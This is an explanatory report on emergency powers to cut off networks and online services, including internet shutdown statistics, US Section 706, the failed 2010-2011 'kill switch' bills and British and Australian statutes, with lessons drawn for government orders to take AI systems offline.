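# Emergency powers to cut off networks and online services, and their lessons for ordering AI systems offline

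## What a disconnection order is

A disconnection order is a binding instruction from a government or a court to cut off a communications network, an online service or a computer system. Governments issue such orders during wars, protests, elections and even school exams. AI systems have recently become targets too. A US order of June 2026 led the company Anthropic to switch off two of its models, and legislators have proposed laws that would let ministers shut AI systems down. An AI halt order is a government order to suspend, restrict or shut down an AI system. Hardly any government has issued one, but many have cut off networks, some of them dozens of times a year. This report examines what governments can learn from those shutdowns about ordering an AI system offline.

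### Networks, services and single systems

The broadest orders cut off a whole network. An internet shutdown is a disruption of internet access or of a communications platform that an authority deliberately orders or causes for a population or a place. A shutdown that removes nearly all internet access in an area is a blackout. Many shutdowns are less complete. Throttling slows a connection, often until it is unusable, without switching it off. One way to do this is to limit mobile phones to the old 2G standard, according to *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Togo's authorities throttled the internet from 9 am to midnight every day for more than two months in 2025, according to *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio's annual survey for the digital rights organisation Access Now.

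A single-service block makes one platform or website unreachable while the rest of the internet stays up. Papua New Guinea's police minister had Facebook blocked for two days in March 2025. Governments also block several platforms at once, as Nepal did in September 2025 when it banned 26 for failing to meet new registration requirements. Over-blocking means cutting off lawful or unrelated services along with the intended target, and narrower orders reduce it. A blackout over-blocks almost by definition, because hospitals and shops lose their connection along with the protest organisers.

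Other orders concern a single system, such as a server, that attackers have entered or could easily enter. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA can send federal civilian agencies an emergency directive, a compulsory instruction about their own systems, telling them to disconnect a product. The agency that runs the machine disconnects it, and the public's internet access is unaffected.

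An AI halt order shares a feature with each of the narrower types. Many people lose one product but keep the rest of the internet, as they do when a government blocks Facebook. The government can also address the order to whoever runs the machines, as it does with an emergency directive.

### Who can switch off what

An internet provider connects homes and offices to the wider internet. It gives each connection an address, carries the traffic and manages capacity. A mobile operator does the same by radio, and is often also an internet provider. These companies control the cell towers, the speed of connections and the direction of traffic, according to Global Network Initiative's *Rights-Respecting Responses to Government Demands for Network Disruptions and Emergency Powers*, a training exercise for telecoms companies and civil society groups. OHCHR points out that where most people can only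 afford to go online by phone, an order to the mobile operators alone may amount to a blackout for the majority.

Each company can cut off only the traffic it carries, so a government usually needs several of them to carry out a shutdown. In 2011 President Mubarak of Egypt ordered four major providers to shut down the internet, and all four complied, according to the thesis *Internet Shutdowns and the Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*. Six carriers implemented the shutdown of Tripoli, in Libya, in May 2025. The more companies an order depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to carry it out. *Network Shutdowns in the DRC*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes an instruction that some companies said had reached them too late and others refused, apparently without further consequences.

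A platform is a service, such as Facebook or WhatsApp, that runs on its owner's servers and lets people exchange messages and posts. Access in a country can be cut off by the owner, who can stop serving that country, or by the country's internet providers, which can stop carrying traffic to the platform. A government with no power over a foreign owner has to get the providers to block the platform.

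A hosted AI model also runs on its provider's servers. A user's request travels over the internet to a data centre, where the model computes an answer and the server sends it back. The user never holds a copy of the model, so the provider can end all use of it, in every country, by declining to process requests. A government may therefore need to send only one letter to one company. Anthropic received the US directive on the afternoon of 12 June 2026 and announced that same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But if a developer has published a model's files for download, the model runs on whatever machines people have copied it to, and no single company can stop it.

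So a hosted model is much easier to stop than a network, at least for the government with authority over its provider. (Any other government would have to ask its own internet providers to block the model, as it would for any other single online service.) But an order sent to one company also gets less scrutiny than an order sent to four or six, any of whose legal departments may question it. Vodafone, the multinational mobile operator, tells its local companies to read government demands as narrowly as the law allows, and to seek clarification or changes when a demand looks too broad or unlawful. When only one company receives the order, more depends on the law behind it and on whoever reviews it.

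### The stages of an order

A disconnection order has seven stages: legal trigger, decision-maker, addressee, technical cut, duration, review, and restoration. Governments often skip one or more of these or leave them vague, and many disputes over shutdowns concern those stages.

The legal trigger is the law that permits the order and the facts that make that law apply. It may be quite specific. Lithuania blocked two Russian social networks in 2025 under an EU sanctions regulation, and Panama cut off a province during a declared state of emergency. Some triggers are dormant powers, which remain in force though governments rarely or never use them. But often nobody outside the government knows what the trigger was. Of the 931 shutdowns that civil society groups recorded between 2016 and 2021, OHCHR counts 228 with no known official justification. The Global Network Initiative adds that some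 demands on companies are informal and have no legal standing.

The decision-maker may be a minister, a regulator, a court, a local official, the police or an army. In 138 of those 931 cases, the groups could not identify the authority that gave the order. Lawmakers can choose how senior the decision-maker must be. In 2013, Egypt discussed an amendment that would have allowed disconnection only on a written decision of the president, with cabinet approval beforehand and a written report to the People's Assembly afterwards. The amendment failed.

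A disconnection order is addressed to whoever must carry it out. For networks, this is usually a private company that depends on the government for its licence and may lose it by resisting. In some countries, according to GSMA's *Mandated service restriction orders (network shutdowns)*, a position paper from the mobile industry's trade body, an operator could also lose its licence or face criminal sanctions just for disclosing the order. The GSMA wants every order to be in writing, state its legal basis and be traceable to the person who authorised it, which suggests that some orders do not meet these standards.

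The technical cut is the change the addressee then makes to the equipment to carry out the order. An operator can turn off mobile data, slow every connection, or filter out one app's traffic. Filtering is the most precise of these and needs the most equipment, often for deep packet inspection, which examines traffic as it passes and can also be used for surveillance. The type of cut also affects circumvention, the ways people reach a network or service despite the order.

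Disconnections vary enormously in length. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* summarises the records of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, in which 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Service blocks are the exception, and those still active have a median duration of more than 900 days. A block disrupts the government less than a blackout does, because banks and ministries keep working, which is probably partly why governments are slow to lift it. The GSMA holds that an order should always specify an end date, but *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year.

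OHCHR asks that a court or another independent body authorise a shutdown in advance, and that the people affected be able to have the order declared unlawful, even after it has ended. Being able to challenge an order after it ends matters because most shutdowns are over long before a court could hear a case, and some judges then treat the case as moot.

Restoring service takes a separate decision, which may have little to do with the original grounds for the disconnection. TikTok returned in the United States after 14 hours offline in January 2025 because Donald Trump, who was about to take office, signalled that he would delay enforcement of the law against it, though the law had not changed. On Annobón, an island of Equatorial Guinea, the authorities cut off the internet in July 2024 after protests, and residents still had no access when Rosson and Anthonio published their survey in March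 2026.

### How often it happens

The best-known count comes from Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition, a network of more than 366 organisations that campaigns against shutdowns. They documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict was the leading trigger, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Another 64 accompanied protests and political instability, 12 accompanied elections, and 11 were meant to stop cheating in exams. These categories overlap slightly, as half of the election shutdowns were also responses to protests. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95, followed by India with 65.

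For these figures, Access Now counts a disruption only if it lasts longer than an hour and its researchers can attribute it to a deliberate act. The researchers try to count decisions, so a government that makes several snap decisions during a month of protests has each one counted, while a single announced policy of cuts for an exam season counts once. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 contained 36 separate nationwide disruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region.

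The total includes platform blocks, which make up a large part of it. Access Now counted 94 of these blocks in 40 countries in 2025, up from 77 in 37 countries the year before. It includes them because billions of people use the internet mainly through messaging and social platforms. Its definition excludes blocks on news websites, which it treats as censorship because readers of a news site mostly receive information rather than exchange it.

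Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* counts a shutdown again in each year it continues into. Of the 313 shutdowns it lists for 2025, 54 were already running when the year began, so roughly one in six was an older decision that nobody had reversed. When 2026 began, 75 shutdowns were still running.

The total also includes disruptions that no official ordered a telecoms company to carry out, such as missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid that took regions offline and a hacker group's attack on internet service in Yemen. OHCHR's narrower definition covers only measures taken by a government or on its behalf. Other shutdowns are missing from the total. Russia's government appears to have imposed hundreds or even thousands of local disruptions in 2025, but Access Now had verified only 17 inside the country when it published. India's figure is comparatively complete because courts have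 required the authorities to publish their orders. In the rest of the world, governments acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns they imposed during protests, and the researchers have to identify the others from traffic measurements, news reports and witness accounts.

The number of decisions is a poor measure of how long people spent offline. The number of shutdowns rose by 3% between 2024 and 2025, while hours of full blackout rose by 47% and hours of single-platform shutdowns by 66%, according to figures Vodafone released in September 2026.

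The Internet Society counts shutdowns by different rules and gets a much smaller number. Mitchell reports 916 shutdowns in 61 countries from 2019 to 2025, and Access Now counted about as many in the last three of those years alone. The Internet Society lists none in North America, while Access Now listed the United States for the first time in 2025 because of TikTok's 14 hours offline.

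## Section 706 and the US president's power to close communications facilities

Counts of internet shutdowns include very few in the United States, but Congress gave the president the power to close radio stations more than a century ago and added telephone and telegraph lines in 1942. Both powers are now in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606). There is no record of a president using Section 706 against the internet, and lawyers disagree about whether the section would allow it.

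### What the president may close or take over

Clause (c) covers radio, which today means mobile phone networks as well as broadcasters. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the president must proclaim an actual or threatened war, a disaster, a "state of public peril" or some other national emergency, or be acting to keep the United States neutral. The president must also consider the step necessary for national security or defence. The president may then, with no time limit, close any radio station and have its equipment removed, let a government department use or control it, or suspend the FCC's rules for radio stations and transmitters.

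Clause (d) gives the president the same options for wire communications, but only after a proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A hurricane or a pandemic could therefore justify closing a mobile network but not a telephone exchange. The wire power expires six months after the war or threat of war ends, and under clause (g) any closure ends with it, but a threat of war may have no clear end, so the six months might never begin. The section also lets Congress end the power sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president. This may no longer work, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by votes that bypass the president.

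Section 706 entitles owners to "just compensation" only when the government uses or controls their facility. An owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest. Clause (e), which sets out this procedure, does not mention closure, so an owner whose station is only closed has no claim under the section. Customers have no claim under it in either case.

The other clauses support these powers. During a war, clause (a) lets the president order carriers to give priority to essential communications, and protects carriers that comply from liability. Clause (b) bans the use of force to obstruct communications in wartime and lets the president send troops to prevent it. Clause (f) does not affect most state tax and police laws. Under clause (h), a person who defies an order faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if the aim was to harm the United States.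 The ordinary fine for a company is at most $5,000, which is trivial for a large operator, so the threat of prison probably matters more.

### From the Radio Act to the Cold War

The radio power goes back to the Radio Act of 1912, under which station licences allowed the president to close or seize stations in war, public peril or disaster. President Wilson used that act in the First World War to put all radio stations under the Navy, as the law professor David Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*

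Telephones and telegraphs needed a separate law, which Congress passed in July 1918. Wilson then took possession of every telephone and telegraph system in the country, from midnight on 31 July, and put the postmaster general in charge. In his proclamation, he told the companies' owners and employees to carry on as usual, so the seizure left the service running. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that the government's control extended to the price of local calls.

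The wire power lapsed after the war, and the 1934 Act renewed only the radio power. In June 1941 Charles Fahy, a senior government lawyer, concluded in the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941) that the president could stop a single outgoing radio message without taking over the station. He found no such statutory power over cables. He thought the president could probably censor them anyway as commander in chief, but that new legislation would settle the matter.

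Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended extending the president's power over radio to wire. The committee reasoned that messages could switch between radio and wire, so controlling only one would achieve little. The country also had several thousand independent telephone companies, and businesses outside the industry owned thousands of miles of line, so there would be no time to negotiate with them all in an emergency. The committee added that no agency planned to take over communications in general. The extension became law in January 1942.

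President Roosevelt had already invoked the radio clause in an executive order of 10 December 1941, which put a wartime board in charge of allocating radio facilities to the military. Opderbeck notes in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012) that the order barred the board from closing or taking over a station unless this was essential to national security and the war effort. JURIST's December 2025 commentary *No Congressional Approval Needed* is therefore wrong that no president has invoked these powers since 1934.

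During the Cold War, planners worried that enemy bombers would navigate by American radio signals, so Congress amended clause (c) in 1951 to cover any device that could guide them from more than five miles away. Under CONELRAD, the civil defence broadcasting plan of the time, most stations would go silent in an alert and the rest would share two frequencies, so that bombers could not home in on them.

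Planning for nuclear war also produced the presidential emergency action documents, secret orders that officials draft in advance for a president to use in a crisis. At least one of them would put Section 706 into effect, according to *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The centre obtained more than 500 pages of records from reviews under George W. Bush, and these suggest that his administration added three more documents on Section 706. By 2008 there were 56 emergency documents in all. One official noted that the statute was "very broad" and reached beyond the common carriers, such as telephone companies, that the FCC regulates. As of 2022 no president had used any of the documents and none had leaked, so the public does not know what they would order a company to do.

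Section 706 is in routine use, apart from its dormant closure power. *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, a training page from the federal disaster agency FEMA, cites the section as the basis for rules on how broadcasters and mobile operators carry government alerts.

### Whether "wire communication" covers the internet

The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection". The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994), also includes all facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Read literally, the definition covers an internet provider's cables and the equipment that directs traffic through them.

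In a 2010 report on a cybersecurity bill, the U.S. Senate's homeland security committee read Section 706 as letting the president take over wire communications and "shut a network down". It gave no argument for this beyond citing the statute. A Homeland Security official had testified only that the government might have authority under Section 706 to direct companies in a cyber emergency. Senator Joseph Lieberman, a sponsor of the bill, said only that the president could "arguably" shut down much of the country's communications, in a statement published by the committee. The sponsors also had a reason to read the old law broadly, because a broad reading let them present their bill as a limit on presidential power.

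The committee doubted that the president could order anything less drastic than closing a network, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic. That doubt is hard to reconcile with Fahy's 1941 opinion that the power to take over a radio station includes the power to stop one message. The wire clause has the same wording about use and control, so a president who followed Fahy could claim the power to filter a network as well as to close it.

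Opderbeck called the committee's reading "dramatic and unprecedented". Clause (c) allows the president to suspend rules for devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which, taken literally, would include anything that runs on electricity. Opderbeck argues that Congress must have meant broadcasting equipment that the government already regulated. The argument is convincing for clause (c), but the committee was relying on the power over wire communications.

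Opderbeck is more worried in a later article. The FCC had claimed authority over internet providers to enforce net neutrality, the principle that they should not interfere with the content they carry. Opderbeck warns that the same claim might bring the internet within Section 706, so net neutrality campaigners could have helped give the president a way to shut it down. The priority power in clause (a) applies to a "carrier", so it matters whether an internet provider counts as one. The closure power in clause (d) requires only a "facility or station for wire communication", however the FCC classifies the company that owns it.

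Most recent commentators assume that Section 706 covers the internet, though some misstate when the power applies. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, from 2020, says a national security interest is enough to close internet networks, but the statute also requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former FCC chair, gave the correct trigger in a speech reported in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, and pointed out that the trigger for wireless is much looser.

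The latest arguments concern broadcasters. In 2026 several US networks declined to carry all of a speech by President Trump on election integrity. Executive Functions' *Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech* considers whether he might retaliate under clause (c) and suggests two defences. One is that Congress was concerned with signals that could guide enemy aircraft. This defence probably would not protect a broadcaster, because the clause already allowed the president to close any radio station before Congress added the language on navigation in 1951.

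The other defence is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to authorise highly consequential powers in clear terms. It would be at least as useful against an internet shutdown. In 1942 Congress was thinking of telephones, telegraphs and cables, and a court could well refuse to read the same words as granting a power to disconnect most of the economy.

### Could the president close an AI data centre?

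Suppose the president proclaims a threat of war and orders the closure of a data centre that runs a hosted AI model. The order would be lawful under clause (d) only if the data centre is a facility for wire communication.

The government could argue that a hosted model is useless without transmission, since requests and answers travel by cable as writing. The statutory definition of wire communication includes "the receipt, forwarding, and delivery of communications", and the model's servers receive and deliver them. It would not matter that an AI company is not a telephone company, because the House committee in 1941 wanted the power to cover lines owned by firms in other industries.

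The company would reply that the definition covers only what is incidental to transmission, whereas a data centre's main function is computing, which transmission merely supports. Its best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The FCC had relied on the same broad wording about facilities and apparatus to order makers of digital television equipment to obey a "broadcast flag", a signal that restricted what viewers could do with a programme. The court struck the rule down because it governed what devices did after the transmission had ended.

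A model computing an answer looks somewhat like a television set after the broadcast. The comparison is imperfect because the exchange with the user continues until the answer is sent back, and because the case concerned the FCC's peacetime powers. But the government's argument would also cover almost any building with networked computers, including hospitals and banks. Even the Senate committee doubted that Section 706 let the president give a power plant orders about its computer networks.

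The clause probably covers the cables and routers that connect the data centre, but probably not the servers that run the model. Power over the connections might be enough, since closing them would take the model offline at that site, along with everything else hosted there. The provider could still run the model from other data centres, so the president would have to close those too. Section 706 gives the president power over facilities, but has no provision for ordering a company to withdraw one product.

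Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher who used to work at the FCC, suggests in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2025) that a president might find it easier to slow a data centre down than to close it. During a war, the president could use clause (a) to make carriers put other traffic ahead of the data centre's, and the carriers would be immune from lawsuits over it. Clause (c) has a looser trigger but would help less, because it covers radio stations and navigational aids, and a data centre is neither.

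### What the section leaves out

Section 706 does not define war, threat of war, public peril or national emergency. The FCC's rules do not clarify these terms because, as Conaty points out, their definition of a wartime emergency is circular: a crisis that permits the president to use Section 706. Conaty would tie the meaning of "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on when a president may send forces into combat.

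The section does not require the president to notify Congress either. A separate law, the National Emergencies Act, is supposed to restrain presidents who declare emergencies. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* counts more than 130 powers that such a declaration makes available, including the power to close communications facilities. But the wire clause depends on war or a threat of war, so the act may not apply to it.

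Section 706 has no proportionality rule. The president has to consider a closure necessary, but does not have to weigh the harm to people who lose their connection or show that a narrower order would fail. Roosevelt's 1941 order was stricter than the statute in this respect. The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, would have allowed action only where it was necessary against an imminent danger, and would have compensated providers and their customers for their losses.

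The section also does not provide for prompt court review. Companies can challenge some FCC licensing decisions through a fast route to the D.C. Circuit, and Conaty proposes a similar route for presidential orders under clause (a). Without one, a company would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit while its network stayed closed, and the old cases favour the president. In *Dakota Central*, the Supreme Court held that a mere abuse of discretion in using the wartime power was "beyond the reach of judicial power".

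Judges might defer less to the president now. The wartime cases were about who ran the telephone system and what it charged, whereas closing the internet would silence millions of people. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down limits on indecent material online, the Supreme Court declined to treat the internet like broadcasting, which has a long history of government supervision. But no court has ruled on a closure of the internet under Section 706, and Congress is under little pressure to settle the question first. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024) called for hearings on the president's powers. When an interviewer asked five months later in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025), Conaty knew of no one trying to reform the law.

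## The 2010 US cybersecurity bill and the "internet kill switch" dispute

In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed an emergency power to respond to cyberattacks, which they presented as a modern alternative to Section 706. Under their Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act (S. 3480), the president could declare a cyber emergency, and officials could then give orders to the companies that run power grids, telephone networks and other vital systems. Critics called this power an "internet kill switch". The bill never became law.

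### The 2009 bill that started the argument

In April 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the Cybersecurity Act (S. 773). It would have let the president declare an emergency and "order the limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" to and from any compromised system belonging to the government or to critical infrastructure. The president could also have disconnected any such system "in the interest of national security", according to Mondaq's *Bill Introduced to Promote Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructure Information Systems*. This second power was apparently broader, since it required no declared emergency.

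InternetNews' *Groups Warn New Cybersecurity Bill Oversteps* reported that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within days to the bill's "extraordinary power over private sector Internet services". Scientific American's *Conspiracy theory* countered that the bill would not let a president stop all internet traffic. The power did apply to particular systems, but the Senate's homeland security committee later described the internet itself as critical infrastructure, and under that description a president could have cut off a great deal.

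A Senate aide conceded that the bill's wording was "imperfect", according to Computerwoche's *Network shutdown bill faces changes, aide says*. The sponsors removed the shutdown power in 2010, as Dark Reading's *Latest Version Of Cybersecurity Act Lessens Presidential Power* reported, but the next bill met the same suspicion. When Lieberman introduced S. 3480, CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) described the idea of a presidential kill switch as "not new".

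### What S. 3480 would have allowed

The committee sent its final version of the bill to the U.S. Senate in December 2010. It allowed the president to declare a national cyber emergency if anyone was exploiting a security risk, or was about to, in a way that disrupted the networks behind critical infrastructure. An attempt at disruption, or a significant risk of it, was also enough. The declaration had to name the infrastructure concerned. The director of a new cybersecurity centre in the Department of Homeland Security would then give the orders.

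Under the bill, only owners and operators of "covered critical infrastructure" had to obey. A system qualified if it was on the department's priority list, belonged to or depended on the country's non-federal networks, and would cause a national or regional catastrophe if disrupted. The bill described a catastrophe in phrases such as "an extraordinary number of fatalities". According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the department's working thresholds included more than 2,500 prompt deaths and more than $25 billion of economic damage in the first year.

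The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill's security rules could apply to more than 50,000 public entities, such as hospitals, airports and fire departments. The committee replied that far fewer could cause a catastrophe, though it misdescribed the estimate as a count of companies. The committee's reading fits the bill better, because a system had to meet all three conditions. But the department had set the numerical thresholds itself and could have lowered them.

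The bill did not list the measures that the director could order, but they had to preserve the reliable operation of the covered system or limit the consequences of a disruption. The director could not take control of a system or carry out surveillance that other laws did not already allow. The director could restrict communications that merely passed over a covered network only if no other measure would work. A large telecoms network could itself be covered, so the director could, as a last resort, have ordered it to stop carrying its customers' traffic. The budget office thought it very unlikely, but possible, that an emergency plan would interrupt telephone or electricity service.

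The bill required every measure to be the "least disruptive means feasible", both for the covered system and for the country's networks as a whole. Section 706 has no such rule. The test considered disruption to infrastructure, so it did not directly measure the harm to people who lost their connection. The director who chose a measure also decided whether it met this test.

These powers would have been of little use against a dangerous AI model. If someone had used a model to attack the power grid, the director could have ordered the grid's operators to block the traffic, but could not have ordered the model's provider to switch off the model unless the provider's own systems were covered infrastructure under threat.

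Measures would lapse after 30 days unless the director explained in writing why they were still necessary and the president reaffirmed the emergency. The sponsors described the limit as 120 days without approval from Congress, but the wording could allow a total of 150, because it permitted one 30-day extension and then up to three "additional" ones. The bill also did not expressly stop a president from declaring a new emergency when the first ran out. Still, the measures would eventually have ended unless Congress passed a joint resolution to continue them, whereas under Section 706 Congress has to act to end a closure early.

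The bill required operators to comply immediately. They could propose a substitute that worked at least as well, but had to follow the original order until the director approved it. Operators who disobeyed faced a civil penalty of unspecified size. Those who complied in good faith were protected from most lawsuits, so a business that lost money when its connection went down could not have recovered the money from the operator. People who suffered serious injury or severe damage to their homes could still sue, and the government would pay.

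### Would the bill have narrowed the president's power?

Lieberman and Collins answered their critics in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's fact sheet *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). They argued that the bill would make a president "far less likely" to use Section 706, which they said gave "nearly unchecked authority" over communications networks. S. 3480 did have safeguards that Section 706 lacks, including a requirement that the president report an emergency to Congress before any measures began, or as soon as possible afterwards with reasons for the delay.

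But the 2010 bill left Section 706 in force, so a president could have used the older power whenever the limits on the new one were inconvenient. The sponsors' claim was therefore a prediction about how presidents would behave.

In some ways the new power was also broader. Unlike the wire clause of Section 706, S. 3480 required no threat of war, and it would have allowed orders to power companies and banks. The committee wrote that the bill would fill a gap in the president's authority, and it is hard to see how it could do that and also narrow that authority. It is fairer to say that S. 3480 added a limited power in the hope that presidents would prefer it to the existing one.

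### The civil liberties objections

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2010) wrote to the sponsors on 24 June 2010, the day the committee approved the bill. It praised several changes, including the time limit and the last-resort rule on blocking traffic. It still objected that the bill did not specify what the government could order, and that the last-resort rule implied "some authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic". Both criticisms are correct. The sponsors could have answered the first by listing the permitted measures, though a list written in 2010 might not have suited an attack years later.

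The trigger was also looser than the sponsors suggested. Collins later told the Senate that a president could act only against an actual or imminent attack that "would disrupt" critical infrastructure with catastrophic results. But the 2010 text required only an attempt, however unlikely it was to succeed. According to the sponsors' fact sheet, the computers of Congress and executive agencies faced 1.8 billion attacks a month. If private infrastructure faced anything like that number, a president could have found a qualifying attempt on almost any day. The main limit on the power was the short list of systems it covered.

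Complaints about secrecy were mainly about the powers the president already had. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported in *Cybersecurity and Civil Liberties* (2012) that the administration had told Congress its existing authority was sufficient, but would name only the Communications Act. In August 2011 the ACLU asked several agencies for their policies on restricting internet access, and by February 2012 it had received no substantive answer. S. 3480 would have improved on this by requiring notice to Congress and the affected companies, though not to the public.

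Court review was the bill's weakest point. A company that disputed its place on the list had to appeal to the department that had put it there and prove an abuse of discretion. It had to obey the rules in the meantime, and no court could review the final decision. CDT urged the sponsors to allow appeals to the federal courts. The emergency provisions included nothing about challenges to emergency orders. A company might have been able to sue under ordinary administrative law, but a 30-day order could easily have expired before a judge ruled.

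### Egypt's blackout and the 2011 bill

The committee filed its report on S. 3480 on 15 December 2010, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. According to ProPublica's list of actions, the bill reached the Senate's calendar but went no further before it expired.

A few weeks later, in late January 2011, President Mubarak shut down Egypt's internet during mass protests. Americans who had heard senators dismiss the kill switch as a myth then saw a president use one. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2015), a law review article, describes protesters carrying signs that read "I want Internet" days into the blackout.

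The three senators tried again on 17 February with the *Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act of 2011*. Bloomberg (2011) reported that it was almost identical to the old bill apart from two changes. The new bill would let companies challenge their place on the list in federal court, as CDT had asked. It also provided that no president or other official "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet", notwithstanding Section 706. According to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011), Collins condemned Mubarak's shutdown when she introduced the bill and called the 1934 act "a crude sledgehammer built for another time and technology".

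Unlike the 2010 bill, this ban would have limited the older power. It is less clear by how much, because the new bill defined neither "shut down" nor "the Internet". Its findings stated that the country had thousands of providers, "making it technically impossible to shut down the Internet". Lieberman made the same argument, according to CIO's *US bill would prohibit Internet 'kill switch'*. If a shutdown was impossible, banning it would not have restrained a president, who could have closed one large carrier or disconnected one city and argued that the internet was still running. The ACLU pointed out a year later that the government could still shut down websites and servers, and block a large part of people's access, without shutting down the whole internet.

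The new bill kept the power to declare a cyber emergency (Infosecurity Magazine, *Senators re-introduce cybersecurity bill, with key difference*). Critics still worried that it would give an American president the kind of authority Mubarak had used (Moscaritolo, 2011, *Updated cybersecurity bill draws continued criticism*). Civil liberties groups continued to oppose any broad government authority over the internet (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2011, *Internet Kill Switch Legislation*).

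### Why the older power survived

The 2011 bill had a hearing in May and then died without a vote, according to LegiScan's *US SB413*, so there is no official reason for its failure. The "kill switch" label probably contributed. By February 2012, the ACLU noted with approval that most of the cybersecurity proposals in Congress contained no new shutdown power. But the label cannot be the whole explanation, because Lieberman and Collins left the emergency power out of their next bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, and that bill failed too, after business groups opposed its security standards.

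So the president kept an older power, Section 706, with far fewer limits than the proposed one, which came with a time limit, a least-disruptive rule and a duty to inform Congress. The civil liberties groups had not wanted this outcome, and the ACLU had also asked Congress to define the president's existing authority narrowly. But it is much easier to stop a new bill than to amend an old law that hardly anyone is using. The sponsors also made it harder to limit Section 706 by putting the ban on shutting down the internet, which their critics broadly supported, in the same bill as the emergency power, which the critics did not support, so both failed together.

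In 2020 members of Congress tried to restrict Section 706 without creating a new power. Representative Anna Eshoo's Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act would have filled two of the gaps in the section by adding a necessity test and compensation rules. It also set a 12-hour deadline for notifying Congress of a shutdown, a stricter rule than that of S. 3480, which would have accepted notice "as soon as possible" in an urgent case. Senator Rand Paul and Representative Tulsi Gabbard went further with the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which aimed to remove the power altogether.

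Neither bill passed, despite support from both a Republican (Paul) and Democrats (Gabbard and Eshoo). No president had ordered a shutdown, so Congress had little reason to hurry. Sponsors now use "kill switch" in the names of their own bills, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, a recent bill on ordering AI systems shut down.

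## Suspension powers that democracies hold and rarely use

Britain, Australia and Canada have counterparts to Section 706 that let a minister cut off telecommunications services on security grounds, but there is hardly any public record of ministers using them. India is the main exception and uses its power frequently. Authorities in democracies have also sometimes cut off phones, Wi-Fi and even a social network without relying on the statutes written for that purpose.

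### The British, Australian and Canadian statutes

Section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003* lets a British secretary of state require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a company to suspend or restrict its service. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for national security, or to protect the public from "any threat to public safety or public health". Ofcom decides what the order should contain but cannot refuse to issue one. Unless Ofcom sets an end date, the suspension lasts indefinitely, and the company can make its case only after Ofcom has given the order. A company that keeps operating commits an offence under section 133.

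There appears to be no public record of a minister using section 132, but this is weak evidence that the power has never been used, because the section does not require ministers to publish a direction or report it to Parliament. Harding's *Could the UK Government shut down the web?* reports that in 2011 the culture department, which then held the power, said only "a very serious threat" such as a major cyberattack would justify using it. The statute sets a much lower threshold.

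Australia's attorney-general could once direct a telecoms company to stop operating any service that was "prejudicial to security". An official memorandum in the Federal Register of Legislation (2016) called this "an extreme measure". By March 2025 the home affairs minister held this power (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), and it is now in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. According to the legal information service AustLII, the minister can direct a company not to use or supply a service if the minister considers its use would be prejudicial to security.

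In May 2026 the company directors' institute AICD (2026) wrote that it understood ministers had never used the existing directions powers. It probably meant the act's general emergency powers, which the government was proposing to extend, so the remark may not cover the telecoms power. The institute objected that the government had not explained how the existing powers were inadequate, which is hard to show if they have never been used.

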